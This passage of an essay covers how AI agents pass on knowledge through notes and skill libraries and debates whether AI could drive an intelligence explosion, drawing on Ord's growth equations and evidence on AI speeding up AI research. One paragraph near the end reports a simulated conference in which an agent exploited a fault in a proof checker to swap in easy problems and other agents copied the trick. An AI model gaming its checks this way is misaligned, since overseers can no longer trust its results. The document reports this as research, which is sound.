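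All six models did worse in a chain than as a lone agent. The notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what the lone agent gained from experience. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the lone agent had after four lives, and for the other two, about as well as it had after two and a half or three.

### Summaries of summaries

A chain differs from a lone agent in three ways: the agent changes, the notes are short, and each writer has seen only one life and the previous note. Liu separated these with two more versions of the chain. In one, agents still received a 300-character note, but its writer could consult the full record of every earlier life. In the other, agents received the full record itself. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's results in the ten worlds where its chains had lost the most:

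| What each new agent received | Average marks |
|---|---|
| A note written from the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life (the lone agent) | 4.24 |

The last two scores are almost the same, so changing the agent made almost no difference. Compressing the full record into a note lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss of 2.59. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost more when summarising a full record.

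These percentages may be too high, because some of the worst chains probably did badly by chance and would have done better on any second attempt. Across all 56 worlds, access to the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%.

Liu's explanation is that notes record conclusions, but a rule that takes several lives to discover is at first only a set of puzzling observations. A writer who doesn't know that a dim lamp matters leaves it out, so the next agent can't compare it with a bright one. The notes support this. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. By the earlier formula for how long a skill lasts, such a fact would survive about nine generations. But when a fact was missing, the next writer supplied it only 14% of the time. The chains were much better at keeping knowledge than at adding to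 it, unlike Henrich's model of net-makers, in which most pupils fall short of the master.

Raising the length limit for notes to 1,500 characters increased GPT-6.1 Sol's average in the ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations nobody had explained yet. Doubling the limit again brought no further gain. Instructions asking the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open produced an average of only 1.57.

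Stronger models still have the problem, but in harder worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in the 13 worlds that the lone agent solved within two lives, but it lost a full mark in the 23 that the lone agent took more than four lives to solve or never solved. The two strongest models lost the most in worlds of machines and crafting. The weaker models could hardly learn the machine worlds even with full memory, so they had little to pass on there and lost more in easier worlds.

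These results don't show that people pass on knowledge better than AI does, because the two studies set different conditions. Tessler's players had two lives, no 300-character limit and the same game as their predecessors, so they could pass on a route as well as a rule. Tessler's players also edited the message they inherited, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-6.1 Sol averaged only 1.98 when Liu asked it to edit its inherited message. Nobody has yet published results for people in Liu's worlds.

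Agents doing real engineering show a similar pattern to those in Liu's artificial worlds. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to 100 attempts at machine-learning competitions and 50 at speeding up programs for graphics chips. The simplest harness discarded the oldest attempts when space ran out. Replacing those attempts with a running summary improved results by only 0.3% on average. Keeping a short digest of every attempt, which the agent could expand into the full record, improved results by 8.6% and was the best method in all six combinations of model and test.

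### Libraries of skills

Developers also give agents *skills*, which are short documents of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent opens when a task needs them. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert-written skills raise the success rate on one benchmark, SkillsBench, by 16.6 percentage points, while skills that agents write for themselves don't match this gain and can lead to worse results than having no skills.

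Guo and colleagues asked six models to improve expert-written skills 30 times in a row without testing them. Success on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% to 25.7%. The models were more likely to lose the expert's points that they would not have written themselves. To measure this, the researchers had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's. Across three benchmarks, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten survived the 30 rewrites, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

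Restoring the points that the models would not have written raised success to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost points raised it only to 30.1%. This is good evidence that losing the expert's special knowledge caused much of the decline. A cook who tried to improve the manioc recipe might ruin it in the same way.

Human toolmakers usually find out whether a change works. Such feedback helps agents too, but they can learn lessons from it that don't carry over to new tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested methods that mostly revise skills after practice. Of 21 skills that improved results on the practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. One revision changed an instruction from creating a summary file when a task required one to always creating one. Results rose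 by five points on the practice tasks but fell by five on new tasks because the agent applied the lesson too widely.

Other libraries have transferred better. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), an agent wrote programs to control a robot through 20 long tasks. As its library grew from nothing to 136 skills learned on other tasks, its success rate rose from 52.9% to 82.2%. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), new agents inherited different amounts of an earlier agent's memory, and those that inherited more solved tasks more often and in fewer steps. In one case, the gain depended on a single discovery, and agents that inherited only memory from before that discovery performed no better than agents with no memory.

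A bigger library isn't always better, because the agent has to find the right skill in it. Tam and colleagues improved results by 4.1% by deleting any skill that the agent had not used for five attempts in a row. The benefit of a library also depends on the model. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex built a compact library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills that it seldom used. The effects of individual ability and accumulated knowledge seem to multiply here, as they did for the Finnish inventors.

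### A study group and a small world

Two other projects tried to reproduce more of the human ratchet. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had four small language models, each with one to four billion weights, solve problems separately and then check each other's answers. A solution entered the shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models also ranked accepted solutions on qualities such as clarity. Once 1,024 solutions had passed, Zhuang trained the models on them and repeated the cycle.

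Zhuang measured accumulation by accuracy on four tests, three in mathematics and one in science. The models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points on average, and 2.9 to 6.5 points more than with the best method for improving a model alone. Removing parts of the system showed which of them mattered:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
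| Without training on accepted solutions | 45.5% |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8% |

The four models averaged about 41.5% at the start, so the group got worse without checking, presumably because the models learned each other's mistakes. This is the study's most useful result, but it comes from problems with definite answers, where checking is unusually easy. The models were also far behind the best of their time, and the group mostly learned to do things that larger models could already do. Because no member left, the experiment is more like classmates revising together than successive generations.

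*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates successive generations of AI agents. The agents live for at most 100 steps in a grid world, where they must find food to survive and can have offspring. They can also leave texts for others to read, edit or destroy. Each population began with 20 agents and could last up to 3,000 steps. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each. Another AI model judged which earlier texts had influenced each new one, and the length of the longest chain of influence was one of the main measures of accumulation.

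| Version | Steps the population lasted | Texts per agent | Longest chain of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, readable texts | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| Agents could not read existing texts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |
| Agents could see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| Last 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |

Agents in the standard version wrote survival guides that later agents combined and extended. Agents told instead to be creative wrote an average of 9.6 texts each but neglected to find food and died out after about 108 steps. *TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates when agents can read earlier texts, face moderate pressure to survive and don't have too much to keep in mind. The last condition is doubtful, since the agents with longer memories produced the longest chains of influence.

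The measure is also weak. Agents who couldn't read existing texts still produced chains of 51, so either ideas spread through conversation or the AI judge detected influence that wasn't there. The judge gave most texts a novelty score of zero. More seriously, the researchers did not test whether later generations were better at anything, and the populations that couldn't read the texts survived the longest. Mesoudi and Thornton's definition of cumulative culture requires changes that improve performance. By that standard, *TerraLingua* shows agents building on each other's writing, but not yet cumulative culture.

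None of these projects clearly meets the stricter test of producing something that no single agent could have invented. *GlossoGen* (2026) comes closest. In that study, strong models invented languages to communicate with each other, and some of these languages could be passed on to weaker models that could not construct one themselves. The bumblebees similarly learned from trained demonstrators something they could not invent on their own. A full ratchet would also require later models to keep improving the language.

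### Which human losses can AI avoid?

AI developers have four ways to pass on what a system has learned, and some preserve more of the knowledge that is usually lost between teacher and pupil.

| Method | What the successor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Everything the model learned in training | Copies the mistakes too, and includes nothing learned since training |
| Sharing the full record | Everything the earlier agent saw and did | Soon becomes too long to read |
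| Training on another model's outputs | Whatever skills the outputs demonstrate | Can lose rare knowledge and spread errors |
| Written notes | The writer's conclusions | Loses what the writer did not understand |

Copying weights avoids the loss completely. But developers have to retrain the model to add what an agent has discovered since training, and Zhuang's results suggest that they should check the discoveries first.

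Training on another model's outputs is more like human teaching, because the student learns from a sample of what the teacher can do. Suppose a useful technique appears in one of every 1,000 answers. A student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen answers has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of never seeing the technique. If it can't produce the technique, its own students won't learn it either. With 5,000 answers the chance falls below 1%, just as a larger population is less likely to lose a skill. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained repeatedly on model outputs lost rare content.

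When agents pass on knowledge through written notes, the losses most closely resemble those between human generations. A human pupil can ask the teacher what a confusing instruction means, but the agents in Liu's chains couldn't ask their predecessors. AI developers could remove that handicap by saving an earlier agent's whole conversation so that a successor can question the agent later.

Sharing the full record worked as well as personal memory in Liu's experiment, but that record covered only eight short lives. An agent that inherits years of work can't read all of it, so it will need summaries. The digests that Tam and colleagues tested are a promising compromise because each one leads back to the original attempt, which an agent can then read.

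## Can AI improve itself without the rest of civilisation?

AI agents that pass on what they learn could use it to build their own successors, the loop I. J. Good described in 1965. Good assumed that designing a better machine mainly takes a good enough mind. But in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no single mind could design a better machine, because most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains.

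### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's answer

Chollet first argued that intelligence works only in a particular situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without other people never develop ordinary human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and few ideas to learn from. If brains were the main limit, he argued, people with extraordinary IQs would already have extraordinary power, but most don't.

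Chollet then applied this to AI. Nobody could build an AI alone, since it takes computers, books, centuries of mathematics and other people's work. He expected a future AI to be in the same position, able to build something greater than itself "no more than any of us can". He also thought Good's loop was already running, since civilisation uses its tools to make better tools. Yet by his measure science advances at a steady pace, because the parts that don't improve hold back the rest.

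Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to almost every paragraph of Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agreed that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass all human knowledge of Go. Children need company, he argued, because our ancestors always had it, so natural selection never favoured a brain that could develop without it, but an engineer might be able to design one.

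Yudkowsky also denied that the cleverest people show how far intelligence can go. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from his life about a mind that is. Treating him as the limit would be like concluding that no human could reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee failed to build a rocket.

His reply on the need for civilisation was that people combine their abilities badly. They exchange ideas slowly by talking, and they can't copy what they know into a newborn child. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. The game is good evidence that a crowd can waste most of its ability, but poor evidence that a mind can do without culture, because Kasparov had spent his life studying other people's games.

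Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky responded by asking what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could run no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI might progress 50 times faster. If so, most of the extra thinking would be wasted, but the field would still make 50 years of progress in one year.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone changed history, but thought that science does accelerate, because it produces tools, such as computer simulations, that speed up further research. He expected this to continue whether or not anyone builds a genius-level AI.

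### An explosion made of many minds

Chollet's argument is about a single AI. Evans and colleagues expect another intelligence explosion, but among many minds. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, as new ways for individuals to think together, and expect the next to come from billions of people and an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a different part and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could create a team of its own.

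They therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge or a lawyer has to do, whoever holds the job. Agents could have similar roles, including some that check the others.

AI could plausibly become more capable this way, but that is no reason to expect the change to be slow or to include everyone. One company could run a large society of agents in its own data centres. Replying to Chollet, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that it matters little whether a system contains one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently.

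*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes three feedback loops of AI improvement that could operate together. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at roughly human level, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI that outdoes large organisations of people.) AI could improve its own design, as evolution improved the brain. It could produce proofs, programs and data for later systems to use, as human culture does. AI agents could also specialise and put the effort they save into further specialisation. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also needed to grow his own food. The paper notes that today's groups of agents gain mostly by working in parallel, so it is uncertain how much specialisation will help them.

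### When the loop runs away

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the mathematics of such loops. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

speed of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *A* is the level that technology has reached. For AI, *A* can stand for efficiency, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing. The other three symbols are constants:

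- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth of *A* keeps falling if β is above zero. AI changes this because better technology also provides more researchers. If a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers and someone doubles their efficiency, it can run 2,000 on the same chips. Labour is then computing power, *C*, multiplied by efficiency:

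L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation gives

speed of progress = δ × C^λ × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

If *r* is exactly 1, *A* grows by the same percentage every year. That percentage keeps falling if *r* is below 1 and keeps rising if *r* is above 1. *r* is above 1 when λ is larger than β, meaning that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it. Kremer's history of population and technology has the same form, with people in place of AI.

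Suppose that λ is 0.7, computing power stays fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| What happens later | Efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

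A modest change in β turns runaway growth into slowing growth, though even the slower case produces a thousandfold gain in 20 years. Nobody expects the runaway case to reach infinity, since something outside the equation would stop it first.

Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, because *A* measures how efficiently AI researchers run, not how clever they are. A million AI researchers might still be bad at work that nobody knows how to score. But they could also make their successors cleverer, which the equation leaves out.

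The equation includes two of the things that Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about, minds (*L*) and accumulated ideas (*A*). Accumulated ideas both help new research and use up the easy discoveries. The equation has no term for experiments, so a researcher who has to wait for a result or can't afford to run the test counts as much as one who has neither problem. But experiments can limit the loop, because each round takes time and researchers need equipment.

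### How long each round takes

AI companies improve their systems in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the *generation time*. If a round always takes at least a week, for example, only 52 rounds fit into a year, so the year's total improvement is finite however much each round adds. A true runaway therefore requires rounds to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined that computers double in speed every two years and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the researchers would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. All the doublings, including the first, would fit into four years.

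Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because engineers have to build and test the new chips. After three and a half years the rounds stop getting shorter, and speed doubles every three months from then on. It never becomes infinite, but it still rises 16-fold a year.

Agents can rewrite the harness around a model in seconds, while training a new model takes months and replacing today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick improvements probably run out if nothing else changes. Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to happen in phases, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over from people, continues at a steady machine pace once rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

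This supports part of Chollet's argument, because the parts of a process that can't speed up limit the rest. But the limit can be very high. Ord notes that if AI made research only ten times faster, with no runaway, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Chollet's evidence that science advances steadily depends partly on how he measured progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so this linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

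There is better evidence that each advance takes more work than the last. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of progress in several technologies with the number of people working on them. Their best-known result, which Genewein and colleagues cite, is that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

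A runaway is still possible if the gain is large enough relative to the extra effort. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common test, which divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the effort behind it. If the result is above 1, the loop can run away. When growth is steady, this ratio equals λ divided by β, so the test agrees with Ord's equation.

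Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The ratio of chip doublings to researcher doublings is therefore nearly five, even though each researcher achieved far less than before. This is a rough figure for one very successful technology, and it attributes to researchers gains that also required better instruments and expensive factories. But it shows that falling research productivity doesn't rule out runaway improvement.

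For AI software the ratio is much less certain. Some algorithms help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones, so a company that keeps buying chips may credit its researchers with gains that came partly from the chips. In Davidson's invented example, new algorithms seem to make training about 3.3 times as efficient in a year when the company also triples its computing power. The gain would be only 2.5 times if computing power stayed fixed. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

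Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI progress will slow much as research gets harder. Training 18 times as many people takes years, whereas a company can run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computing power. They estimate that the useful computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year, which would be enough to run that many copies in a little over a year.

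However, only part of that growth comes from AI research. That growth combines better chips (1.5 times a year), more spending on chips (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). If algorithms kept improving at the same rate without better chips or more spending, the same 18-fold increase would take about 2.6 years. The rest of the economy currently contributes a lot, but in this calculation losing its contribution would slow the growth but not stop it.

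### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Testing a new idea for training AI takes computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They might do so by designing better tests or learning what they need from small ones. If they can, a software loop could run away on a fixed set of chips under the same condition as in Ord's equation. If they can't, AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. The loop would then run away only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

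One study looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing got cheaper compared with staff. It used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between computing and researchers. A value of 2.58, for example, means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use about 2.6% more computing per employee. Computing and researchers can largely replace each other only if the value is above 1.

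| What researchers need | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Researchers and computing can replace each other |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest current models | −0.10 | Researchers are of little use without experiments |

The negative value is impossible in theory, but it is close enough to zero that chance could explain it. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

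The estimates differ because models grew so quickly that a test at nearly full size became more expensive, even though each unit of computing became much cheaper. Which estimate is relevant depends on whether small tests can be used to predict what will work in a large model. Some algorithms help only at large scale, which is a reason to doubt that small tests are reliable.

The study shows that the question is important, but neither of its estimates is reliable enough to answer it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

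A middle position is also possible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same computing power, ten times the labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and 1,000 times the labour would make it 45 times as fast, close to Yudkowsky's guess of 50.

A fixed supply of experiments can still stop a runaway, even if experiments aren't indispensable. In the faster of the two worked cases, λ was 0.7 and β was 0.5. If labour makes up only 55% of research effort, as Tadepalli's model defines it, the benefit of extra researchers falls from 0.7 to 0.55 × 0.7, or about 0.39. That is below β, so *r* falls from 1.2 to about 0.89 and growth slows. These values are only illustrative.

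### Seven things that could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions, along with what might overcome each of them:

| Friction | How it could slow AI | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good new material for training | Simulations, practice and material that AI produces |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
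| Limits of neural networks | Today's kind of model never reaches human level | Research on new designs, with help from AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly measure general ability beyond the human level | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
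| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or laws hold developers back | Competition between companies and countries |

The abstraction problem is the closest to Chollet's argument. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton. They doubt that it could reach general relativity. That seems right, but no one person from that time could have done so either. People needed centuries of observations and new mathematics, and the example doesn't show how quickly a large group of AIs with telescopes might get there.

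Evaluation could be a more immediate difficulty, because a self-improvement loop can improve only what someone can measure. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder statements. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with an easy one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and then started a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheats. This suggests that a group that improves itself needs referees with some authority, as Evans and colleagues argue.

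### What AI already does in AI research

Current practice suggests that better ideas matter more than bigger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company may need to run many experiments to find an algorithm whose final training run needs little computation.

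His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

There is some evidence that AI has begun to improve itself. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

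The estimates are uncertain. The pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times what it had been, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

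Others explain the increase differently. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and still continuing), points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Research agents were too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have come from the same change in training, adopted later. If so, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a roughly constant pace, whereas it should keep accelerating if AI research agents are driving it.

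Large gains in one kind of work can also have a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If engineering takes 40% of a project's time, doing it 1.6 times as fast shortens the project to 85% of its original length, a speed-up of about 1.18. Even if engineering took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67, because the other 60% would remain.

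Research is easiest to automate where a computer can score each attempt. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. In 2025 it found algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

Decisions about which research is worth doing are harder to score. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to more complex work. Ord also warns that AI may stop improving at tasks whose results nobody can reliably check.

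Good judgement matters most when computing power limits how many experiments AI researchers can run. They then have to choose which proposals to test, and bad choices would slow the self-improvement loop.

### What the cultural view rules out

The cultural view gives good reason to reject an intelligence explosion that starts with one brilliant mind, little knowledge and no help. Franklin's crew could not reinvent Inuit technology in two years, and no one has built anything like science alone. But AI companies do not work this way. Their models have already learned from a large part of what people have written, and the companies can run thousands of copies and test the models' ideas on computers. Agents still lose some of their discoveries when they pass them on in notes, but companies can work on that problem.

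AI research also depends less on the outside world than most research does. A new drug has to go through years of trials in patients, while a new training method needs only chips, electricity and a way to tell whether the model got better. Chollet's argument that intelligence can't improve apart from its surroundings therefore applies least to AI research, the field he was writing about.

The view that intelligence grows through accumulated culture and institutions is more convincing about what AI could do next. A system that became excellent at AI research would still have to learn medicine, politics or manufacturing partly from contact with patients, voters and factories.

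AI can depend on civilisation without always having to wait for it. An AI company can use existing power stations and keep improving its software on chips it already owns. It has to wait only when it needs something new from the rest of civilisation, such as a better chip factory, the result of a clinical trial or a decision about what to build. Without new chips, the software could become a thousand times better or only a few times better before progress became very slow, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find and how well thinking can replace experiments. Nobody has yet measured either factor accurately enough to predict how much the software would improve.
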